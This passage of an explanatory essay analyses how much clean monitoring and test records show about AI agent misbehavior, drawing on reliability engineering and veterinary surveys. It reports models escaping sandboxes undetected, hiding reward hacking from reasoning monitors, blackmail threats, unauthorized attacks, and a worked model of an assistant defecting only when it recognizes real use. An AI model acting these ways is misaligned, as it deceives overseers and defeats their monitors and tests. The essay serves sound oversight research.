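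Safeguards can also fail together. A company that runs two monitors might multiply their failure rates and conclude that both will almost never miss the same case. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines this reasoning for systems that run three separately written versions of a program and take a vote. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and failures were independent, any two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose joint failures actually happen once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would still most likely show none, and engineers could easily take that as confirmation of independence. They would then overstate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

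Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure is a sign that the input is hard and that other versions will probably fail on it too. Similarly, two monitors built on the same AI model could well miss the same incidents.

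### New models and new permissions

The rule of three also assumes that p stays the same across all tasks. Suppose a company has completed 100,000 tasks without an incident, but has replaced the underlying model every 10,000 tasks. If all ten models behave identically, the ceiling is 3 in 100,000. If the earlier models' results are irrelevant to the latest model, only the last 10,000 tasks count and the ceiling is 3 in 10,000. The right figure is probably between these, but it is hard to say where. Littlewood and Strigini faced the same problem with conventional software and concluded that no convincing measure of similarity between two programs existed.

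A new permission can be a bigger change than a new model. If an agent has just gained access to the payroll system, it had no earlier opportunities to misuse payroll data, so the count of incident-free opportunities for that kind of misbehavior starts at zero. A record from one setting also doesn't automatically apply in another, since an agent that can recognize a test may misbehave at a different rate outside it.

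Even fixing a fault interrupts the record of failure-free operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce another fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new one might be. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. An AI developer that retrains a model after an incident faces a similar problem.

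The robotaxi company Waymo shows what can happen when conditions change. Waymo says that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human benchmark excludes freeways. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", after three had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that California had already restricted the freeway service in May over similar incidents. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed the service from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

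Nobody was hurt in the November incidents, and they don't refute the crash figures for surface streets. But regulators couldn't have used those figures to predict how the cars would handle roadworks on a freeway. Bryan Reimer of MIT also told Sataua in an interview that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the cars on the road today may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles.

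### Rare, severe failures

A single ceiling for "misbehavior" combines harms of very different sizes. Suppose a misplaced file costs a company $100 and a serious break-in costs $10 million. After 10,000 tasks with neither, the ceiling on each rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, misplaced files would cost an average of 3 cents per task and break-ins $3,000. Ten thousand tasks without an incident are enough evidence for misplaced files but far too few for break-ins. Each level of severity therefore needs its own ceiling, based on how much of that harm people would accept.

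Kalra and Paddock made this calculation for self-driving cars. Americans suffer about 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would need 1.6 million miles without a crash, 3.9 million without an injury, or 275 million without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about a month for the crash test, two months for the injury test and 12.5 years for the death test.

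If the ratio of injuries to deaths were the same for self-driving cars as for human drivers, about 70 to one, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to bound both rates. But computers may fail in different ways from people, and self-driving cars could cause many more deaths per injury. Similarly, an AI agent that seldom makes small mistakes might still do something disastrous in a rare situation, and there aren't enough disasters on record to know the ratio of small mistakes to disasters.

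The 275-million-mile figure also applies only if there are no deaths. If some deaths occur, as Kalra and Paddock expect, the fleet would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate its death rate to within 20%. If its true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish the cars' safety by test-driving alone before releasing them.

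Ten years later, Waymo's cars have covered nearly 275 million miles, mostly while carrying paying passengers. Ordinary crashes are common enough to measure directly. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Crashes with serious injuries are much rarer, and Waymo reports none in three cities. The rule of three gives a different upper bound on the rate in each of them.

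| City | Miles without a serious-injury crash | Human rate per million miles | Ceiling at 3/n | Ceiling at 3.7/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Atlanta or Austin, but the three records support different conclusions. In Los Angeles, the upper bound on Waymo's crash rate is well below the human rate whether the multiplier is 3 or 3.7. In Austin, it is below the human rate only with a multiplier of 3. The Atlanta record is too short to exclude a rate higher than that of human drivers.

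Software in civil airliners often has to meet a far stricter requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. According to Littlewood and Strigini, even this would leave about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so the requirement isn't excessive. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

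Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the required testing nearly enough. Littlewood and Strigini report tests of a command and control system in which total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The most active faults show up first, and those that remain are harder to find, and fixing each one helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

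Butler and Finelli mention one exception, a system that works slowly in real use but can be tested quickly. If it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. But copies working in the same few environments add little evidence, as the table of environments shows.

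Having more users doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose people would accept a certain disaster at most once in 30 years. By the rule of three, it would take 90 years of operation without one to show that the rate is that low, however many tasks are run per day. A fleet ten times as large gathers evidence ten times as fast, but its rate per task must also be ten times lower to stay within the same limit. Operation without incident can therefore quickly show that an agent rarely causes everyday trouble, but it would take generations to show that disasters of this kind are rare enough.

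Safety engineers have responded in several ways. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, while recognizing that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Others add evidence about how engineers built the system, although Littlewood and Strigini thought this would improve only modestly on a clean test record. They also describe how to avoid needing such reliability. British guidelines for nuclear power let designers assume a failure rate no lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so a plant that needs a lower risk must have separate safety mechanisms. For the accounting firm, the equivalent would be a payroll backup that no agent has permission to delete.

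## What zero detections mean when the detector misses cases

The ceilings so far assume that whoever checks the runs misses nothing. Real monitors miss some cases, and allowing for this takes one extra term. Let s be the monitor's sensitivity. A run leads to a detection only if the agent misbehaves, with probability p, and the monitor notices, with probability s. The chance that n independent runs produce no detection is therefore (1 − sp)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving as before gives

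p ≈ 3/(sn).

The rule of three assumes that the detector catches every case (s = 1). A monitor that catches one case in ten raises the upper bound on the incident rate tenfold, so 10,000 runs without a detection give the same bound as 1,000 perfectly checked runs without an incident.

A company may also want to know whether its stored transcripts contain any misbehavior. If k of them do, a scan of the whole archive will miss all k with probability (1 − s)^k, provided the misses are independent. The table shows the largest k for which this probability is at least 5%, next to the ceiling on the rate.

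| Sensitivity | Ceiling on the rate after 10,000 runs | Cases a day at that rate, with a million tasks | Past cases that a clean scan could plausibly have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% | 300 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.033% | 333 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.06% | 600 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.3% | 3,000 | 28 |
| 1% | 3% | 30,000 | 298 |

The last column would be the same for an archive of ten million runs. A scan with 90% sensitivity has a 10% chance of missing a single break-in, no matter how many harmless transcripts the archive contains. If a company announces that its agents have never entered a system without permission, it is relying entirely on the scan's sensitivity, s.

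### How veterinarians show that a herd is healthy

Veterinarians face the same problem when they have to show that a herd is free of disease, for instance before its owner can sell animals abroad. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, pointed out that most such surveys assumed a perfect test, an infinite population, or both, and that these assumptions are almost always wrong.

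Survey planners first choose a prevalence they want to rule out, called the design prevalence. AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance* gives the chance that a survey of n animals finds the disease as 1 − (1 − s × P)^n, where P is the design prevalence and s is the test's sensitivity. Setting this chance to 95% and solving for P gives approximately 3/(sn), the same ceiling as before.

That formula treats the herd as infinite. In a small herd, each healthy animal tested makes it more likely that the remaining ones are infected, so Cameron and Baldock used the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If false positives never occur, the chance that a survey finds nothing is

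P(no positives) = Σ P(y infected animals in the sample) × (1 − Se)^y,

where the sum runs over every possible y.

*Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* applies the method to a consignment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. With a perfect test, an importer would have to swab 63 animals to have a 95% chance of at least one positive, whereas the infinite-herd formula gives 99. With a test that detects 80% of infections, the number rises from 63 to 79. With a test that detects only half, no sample would be large enough, because swabbing all 100 animals would still leave a 12.5% chance (0.5^3) of missing all three infections.

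The full method also allows for false positives. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains that an analyst can be 95% confident that prevalence is below the design level as long as the number of positives doesn't exceed a calculated cut-point. The result can also be inconclusive. *Monitoring Pathogens in Free-Living Large Herbivores in a Nature Reserve in the Netherlands* compares two hypotheses, that prevalence is at or above the design level and that it is below. If the probabilities for both are high, the study treats the evidence as insufficient, even when every sample was negative.

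AI companies could borrow this practice. Before a search, they would state the rate of misbehavior they hope to rule out, and afterwards they would say so if the search had been too weak to rule it out. They would first need to know how sensitive their monitors are.

### Planted cases

Evaluators usually measure a monitor's sensitivity by planting transcripts of known misbehavior among ordinary ones and counting how many of the planted ones it flags. Suppose it flags all 20. A monitor with sensitivity s would do this with probability s^20, which is 5% when s is about 0.86. At 95% confidence, a perfect score on 20 cases therefore supports only a sensitivity of about 86% or better. Supporting a sensitivity of 95% would take 59 planted cases without a miss, and supporting 99% would take 299.

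The accounting firm that found nine of its ten fake break-ins estimated its sensitivity at 90%, but by the same standard it can claim only a sensitivity of at least about 61%. Anthropic's wider scan found all four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which supports a sensitivity of at least about 47%.

Uncertainty about the detector's catch rate adds to uncertainty about the misbehavior rate. If a company has 10,000 runs without a detection and its detector caught all 20 planted cases, combining the two 95% bounds gives a ceiling on the misbehavior rate of 3.5 in 10,000. But either bound could be wrong, so the combination guarantees only 90% confidence. To guarantee 95% overall, the company could calculate each bound at 97.5%, which raises the ceiling to 4.4 in 10,000.

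A larger difficulty is that real cases may not resemble the planted ones. AISI checked one of its monitors, which looks for cheating in tests, against examples that people had found by hand. These examples were real rather than invented, but the cases people find tend to be conspicuous. In one example, a model given a hacking task that was impossible because of a misconfiguration tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert. AISI sensibly presents the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

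If a monitor finds 90% of the kind of case that testers planted and none of another kind, and real misbehavior is an even mixture of the two, its overall sensitivity is 45%. Nobody usually knows the proportions of the mixture, however. Let v be the rate of misbehavior that the monitor can detect and h the rate of misbehavior that hides itself so well that the monitor never detects it. The chance of a clean record is then

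(1 − sv)^n.

The hidden rate h does not appear in this expression. The record would be the same whether hidden misbehavior occurred in none of the 10,000 runs or in 1,000 of them, so it sets no upper limit on h.

Testers can partly get around this by asking a capable model to produce the cases. AISI did so by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives the results for the weakest sandbox. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. A newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, reached 32%.

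These percentages leave out refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor's miss rate for successful escapes could be higher than 45%, because some of the other attempts may have failed rather than been caught, so its sensitivity to successful escapes was at most 55%. It did catch nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. As in DeepMind's check with an instructed model, an agent acting for its own reasons might be easier or harder to catch.

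### Ten thousand false alarms

Lowering a monitor's threshold usually helps it catch more misbehavior, but also produces more false alarms. When misbehavior is rare, false alarms can greatly outnumber correct ones even if the monitor seldom makes a mistake.

Suppose an agent misbehaves once in a million runs, and a monitor catches 90% of real cases and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless runs. Ten million runs will contain about ten real cases. The monitor will catch about nine of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm makes misbehavior about 900 times as likely, but this raises the probability only from one in a million to about one in 1,100.

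At five minutes each, the alarms would take one person about 21 working weeks to review. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99.9% of the time, and even a conscientious one might start to skim after the first few thousand. If the company reviews a random 5% of the alarms, and would recognize every real case in that sample, there is still about a 63% chance that the sample contains none of the nine real cases its monitor flagged, and the company could then report no verified cases.

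Counting the alarms wouldn't reveal the real cases either. The number of false alarms would vary by about 100 in either direction by chance, so nine extra alarms would not stand out.

*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that when an infection is absent or rare, investigators pursue any positive result until they have confirmed it or ruled it out. Veterinarians can therefore often ignore false positives in their analysis. This follow-up is feasible for a survey of a few hundred animals, but an AI company with 10,000 alarms may not do the confirmatory tests, and without them it may be wrong to assume there are no false positives.

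A second, more careful check can reduce the number of alarms that people have to review. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and passes on 90% of the real ones, reviewers will receive about 100 false alarms and eight real ones. But overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%, and it would fall further if the reviewers missed some cases. APHIS, the US Department of Agriculture's animal health service, warns survey designers that making false positives nearly impossible reduces sensitivity, and tells them to allow for this in the sample size. AISI revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false positives before estimating how many cases the monitor missed. In 3/(sn), s should be the sensitivity of the whole process, including the people who decide which alarms are real.

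### When the count falls

A company may detect fewer incidents because it has trained its agents to behave better or because its monitor has become worse at finding them. If incidents rise by half while the monitor's sensitivity falls by half, the number detected falls by a quarter.

Google found something like this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The results are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

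During training, hacking-related language in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who tracked only the language in the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

The highest possible sensitivity of a monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the associated features, every 1,000 at the start would have become 1,260 at the end. The model would have mentioned about 801 of these, down from 888, and left about 459 unmentioned, up from 112.

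Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the decline, but two small runs can't show how large the effect would usually be.

Similar accidents have happened elsewhere with less visible effects. OpenAI discovered that programs scoring some of its recent models during training had been able to read the models' reasoning. It found no clear loss of monitorability (how readily a monitor can catch a model's misbehavior), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and notes that Anthropic has also scored its models' reasoning by accident. ("CoT" is chain of thought, a model's written reasoning, and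 "RL" is reinforcement learning.) OpenAI's finding is a null result, so its value depends on how small a loss the tests could have detected.

### How much reasoning remains visible

Google's accident affected one small run. The reasoning of the most capable models has also become less informative to monitors, apparently for reasons largely unrelated to accidents.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explained in December 2025 that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. OpenAI warned at the time that this advantage might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether models could control the content of their reasoning when asked to. The models were surprisingly bad at it, which OpenAI considered good news because such models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning from a monitor.

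Cheng observes that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning more strongly than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures this control did not yet exist. Until then, the lack of reported problems with the model's reasoning showed only that nobody had a test for them.

By September the evidence was less encouraging. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's reasoning compared with earlier models. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak as saying that such monitoring was a core part of the company's safety strategy and had no good substitute.

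OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (November 2026), which Korbak also worked on, investigated the causes. It studied two abilities that make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor: solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Unwritten reasoning improved as the underlying model got better at predicting text, which is the main aim of pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Some architecture changes improved it too. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase control over written reasoning.

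The last of these findings complicates OpenAI's March finding that control declined quickly with more post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. The effect may depend on the kind of training, and neither ability directly measures how often a monitor would miss misbehavior. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that together they suggest that models become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to be better at unwritten reasoning, and calls on all the leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models. If this relationship holds generally, the loss of visibility is partly a side effect of the progress developers are aiming for.

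AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own pre-release tests of models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

The change is clearest in mathematics. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had previously tested solved problems of about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent study of a wider range of tasks, put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team had earlier predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the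 end of the decade.

AISI also found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though doing so over tens of thousands of words was still difficult. This shows what models can do when instructed, but AISI doesn't report how often they do it in ordinary use. OpenAI observed that its agents, without any such instruction, wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored.

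Some misbehavior is still easy to see in an agent's reasoning. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter their own run records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning was transparent on those occasions. METR found no evidence that an agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

These findings mean that a monitor's sensitivity can change whenever the model it watches changes. Suppose a monitor found 80% of planted cases from last year's model but would find only 40% from this year's. After 10,000 runs without a detection, the true ceiling would be 7.5 in 10,000, but a company still using last year's figure would calculate 3.75 in 10,000. The company would have to plant new cases produced by the new model to discover the difference.

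AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning to carry out. So a clean record is better evidence against a long, elaborate plan than against a short one. The agent that deleted the accounting firm's payroll records needed only a password and a few commands, so it might have written very little about what it was doing.

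## What tests that find no misbehavior show

Companies can give their agents test tasks that offer an opportunity to misbehave, instead of waiting to see whether they misbehave in real work. A test that finds no misbehavior is reassuring only if the agent would have acted the same way in real work, and an agent that can recognize a test might act differently during one.

### A thousand clean tests

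Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, imagine a company that fears its new coding assistant might deliberately write insecure code. It runs the assistant on 1,000 tests and will release it, for 10,000 uses, only if no test reveals insecure code. Before testing, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned assistant always tries to write secure code, while a misaligned one prefers to "defect" by writing insecure code once it is in real use.

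An AI assistant doesn't need real desires to behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that could detect an emissions test and reduce emissions until it ended.

In the simplest version of the model, a misaligned assistant defects on a random 1% of inputs, both in tests and in real use. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, while an aligned assistant always passes. If the odds of misalignment were even before testing, a clean record lowers them to about 1 to 23,000.

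That result depends heavily on the assumed 1% defection rate. An assistant that defected on 0.1% of inputs would pass 37% of the time, and the probability of misalignment after a pass would be 27%. At 0.01%, it would pass 90% of the time, and the probability would be about 47%. The rule of three also can't rule out defection this rare, and neither calculation accounts for an assistant that tries to deceive its testers.

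Now suppose that a misaligned assistant plans ahead but can't distinguish tests from real use. It gains one point for each insecure program it writes after release, and nothing for secure programs or for being kept off the market. If it defects with probability p on every input, its expected score is

(1 − p)^1000 × p × 10,000.

This is highest when p is 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 27%. But at that rate, an assistant that passes will write about 10 insecure programs in real use, compared with 100 at a 1% rate.

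If the company ran 10,000 tests instead, the assistant would defect a tenth as often, which would cut the expected number of insecure programs from ten to one. Its chance of passing would still be 37%, and the probability of misalignment after a pass would still be 27%. More tests would therefore make the product safer without making the company more confident that the assistant was aligned. If the assistant valued each secure program after release more than about a thousandth as much as an insecure one, it would never defect, because the risk of losing its release would be too great.

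The assistant can defect more often if it recognizes some of the tests. If it recognizes 99% of them, it can behave well in those and defect only when it sees no sign of a test. Only about ten of the 1,000 tests can then catch it, so the company has in effect run ten tests. The assistant's rate of defection on inputs it cannot identify can reach about 10% before it is likely to be caught.

Signs of real use help the assistant even more. Suppose 1% of real tasks contain something that never appears in a test, such as a reference to a very recent event. If the assistant writes insecure code only when it sees such a sign, it will pass any number of tests and still write 100 insecure programs after release. With 1,000 tests, this is its best strategy if more than about one in 1,000 real tasks contains such a sign.

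Finally, the assistant might write flaws that the testers cannot identify as flaws. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how easily this can happen when testers record only whether an agent passed. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considered it. OpenAI's o3, for example, considered underperforming on a capability test before answering honestly. Reading transcripts would reveal the difference in that case, but not if the agent hadn't written down its plan.

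The table applies the model to all these cases. The figures for the first two rows come from Kovařík and colleagues, and the other rows use the illustrative numbers above.

| What a misaligned assistant does | Chance it passes 1,000 tests | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Insecure programs in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on 1% of inputs regardless | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
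| Plans, but can't recognize tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Plans, and recognizes 99% of tests | 37% | 27% | 1,000 |
| Plans, and recognizes 1% of real tasks | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Plans, and recognizes every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Writes only flaws that testers can't identify | 100% | 50% | up to 10,000 |

Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking such simple models too literally. A real assistant may not know how many tests it faces, and few people would put the prior probability that it is scheming at 50%. But a system can adapt to a test without planning anything. In one experiment they cite, researchers bred digital organisms and removed those that replicated too fast during tests, and the organisms evolved to replicate fast at all other times. AI training could have a similar effect if developers repeatedly correct a model for misbehavior in settings that look like tests.

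### Can agents recognize tests?

Suppose an agent recognizes some fraction, a, of its tests and always behaves well in those. If the tests it recognizes are otherwise like the rest, n tests that find no misbehavior put an upper limit of about 3/(n(1 − a)) on its misbehavior rate in real work. When an agent recognizes 90% of its tests, the evidence is therefore as weak as if a monitor had missed 90% of cases of misbehavior. The fraction a is hard to estimate because an agent may recognize a test without saying so.

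Google DeepMind's researchers found little evaluation awareness in the tests they built from their own safety codebases. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They examined whether the models could distinguish tests from real use and whether they would sabotage safety research. Such sabotage could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes an updated version of the method for newer models.

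A commenter on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* pointed out that AISI had found much more evaluation awareness than DeepMind. AISI had, among other things, shown a model two transcripts, one from a test and one from comparable real use, and asked which was which. DeepMind's researchers hadn't tried this and expected it to raise their figures too. But they considered the result an upper bound, possibly a loose one, because picking out the test from two transcripts is easier than recognizing a single task as a test without being told to look for one. They also thought that Claude models were more aware of tests than Gemini models, and that AISI's codebases, adapted from outside projects to resemble Anthropic's, were less realistic than DeepMind's own.

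Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve a model's behavior. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study that set such tests in four production codebases, found that this awareness usually suppresses scheming, but that models sometimes sabotaged the code despite recognizing the test. onexerxes quotes a DeepMind finding that Gemini's reasoning about how contrived a test is can increase its rate of undesired actions. One reason may be that the model thinks the test measures its skill at deception and tries to pass. Evaluation awareness can therefore make the misbehavior rate in tests lower or higher than the rate in real work, and the direction may differ between models.

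### What recent clean results rule out

DeepMind's tests from May 2026 were honeypots, a computer security term for decoys that attract attackers. Each test offered a chance to misbehave that an honest agent would have no reason to take. In some, a Gemini model reviewed code and could insert bugs while proposing fixes. In others, it worked as a coding agent with ordinary developer tools and had to add a feature. The researchers planted no weaknesses in the code.

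No model schemed in the runs without added prompts. The researchers also tried ten prompts that encouraged a model to be more goal-directed or more aware of its situation, without giving it a hidden goal. Only two of these prompts led to scheming, and only in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These results are good evidence that the models don't readily sabotage safety code when doing ordinary work on it.

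The clean result is much weaker evidence that such sabotage is rare enough to ignore. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* doesn't give the number of runs, so the rule of three can't be applied. Even if it did, repeated runs on a few codebases would count as fewer independent runs. The researchers would have considered unprompted sabotage of the code strong evidence of misalignment, but they rightly conclude from the clean result only that current Gemini models "do not appear to be coherently misaligned".

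Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report on Google's tests of the model before its release in October 2026. Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. The lack of sabotage is evidence against a strong tendency to disable oversight, but it is little evidence about the harm an agent might do while pursuing its assigned task. According to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), outside testers told Argon agents the following month never to give up on an impossible task, and the agents attacked a real organization's website without authorization.

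In Anthropic's blackmail test, a model has access to information about an extramarital affair and learns that another model will replace it. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, which Kovařík and colleagues cite as an example of behavior that thought experiments had predicted. Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have made no such threats in the test.

A few clean runs are enough to show that these models differ from Opus 4. A model that still blackmailed in 84% of runs would have only a 2.6% chance of two clean runs in a row (0.16²), so the clean results rule out anything close to that rate in this scenario. But they are weak evidence about other scenarios, because the test is now famous and recent models, which learn from much of the public internet, may well recognize it. Anthropic's pre-release audits also missed the behavior behind its four incidents, which involved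 unauthorized access rather than blackmail.

A search that covers many scenarios can help with this. In summer 2026, Anthropic looked for misalignment by running simulations with models from many developers. Its first case study is about covert sabotage, in which a model secretly alters the work instead of refusing it or raising a concern. The scenario is a fictional safety project at an AI company, and in one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro is working at Google DeepMind. This model is closely related to the one DeepMind had tested in its honeypots, and possibly the same. But Anthropic was looking for situations in which a model would misbehave, whereas DeepMind wanted to know whether its models misbehave in the kind of work it gives them.

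Some null results come from tests of ability rather than inclination. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann et al., 2026) presents five tests of how well models can reason about and get around oversight, and eleven of how well they understand themselves and their situation. None of the models tested showed concerning levels of either ability. The researchers argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming.

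Finding that a model is unable to scheme shows more than a honeypot test that finds no misbehavior, because a model without the ability can't scheme in any setting, including untested ones. But this conclusion holds only if the model was trying its best, since a model might underperform on purpose, and only until a more capable model arrives. The models that escaped AISI's simulated sandboxes without triggering the monitor suggest how quickly such a result can become outdated.

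### Conditions that ordinary use seldom meets

Even so, a few minutes of testing can reveal misbehavior that millions of ordinary tasks might not. For example, in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked two older open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, to transfer money in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum into several transfers. Some requests were plain, while others described the transfer as an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, claimed special authority or invoked an emergency.

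The researchers presented each request three times: in a chat without tools, with a transfer tool that let violations go through, and with a tool that blocked them. There were 50 requests of each kind, for a total of 1,500 runs. Neither model advised breaking the rules when it received a plain request in chat, but the results were very different once the models had a tool.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1, with tools | Mistral 7B, with tools |
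|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Invokes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Llama 3.1 gave no improper advice in 250 chats, which supports an upper limit of about 1.2% on how often it would do so. That limit is correct for chat, but it would have been far too low for the same model with a transfer tool.

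Mistral's results show why it helps to vary test conditions on purpose. Even with tools, it never broke the rules on plain requests, so a company that saw only those would have thought it reliable. Suppose that one real request in 10,000 describes the transfer as an internal adjustment. The company would have to observe about 39,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing a violation. A tester who knew to use that description would have a 99% chance of seeing one within three requests.

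One limit of the study is that it compares what a model writes with what it does, since a model without tools can't make a forbidden transfer. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly in chat, but in the results Mistral gave improper advice in 18% of chats about arithmetic or emergencies. The researchers attribute this mostly to misreading the rules, which may also explain some of the forbidden transfers. Both models are also far weaker than current ones. These limits don't affect the main lesson that the rate of misbehavior can depend much more on the situation than on the number of runs.

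Yu and colleagues also found that counting only completed violations can halve the reported rate. On requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted forbidden transfers 82% of the time when the system blocked them, but completed them only 41% of the time when the system allowed them.

### Predicting rare behavior from small samples

A test that creates rare conditions doesn't show how often they occur in real use. A developer who wants to predict a model's behavior over a billion requests has to extrapolate from a much smaller sample, and a sample with no misbehavior provides very little to extrapolate from.

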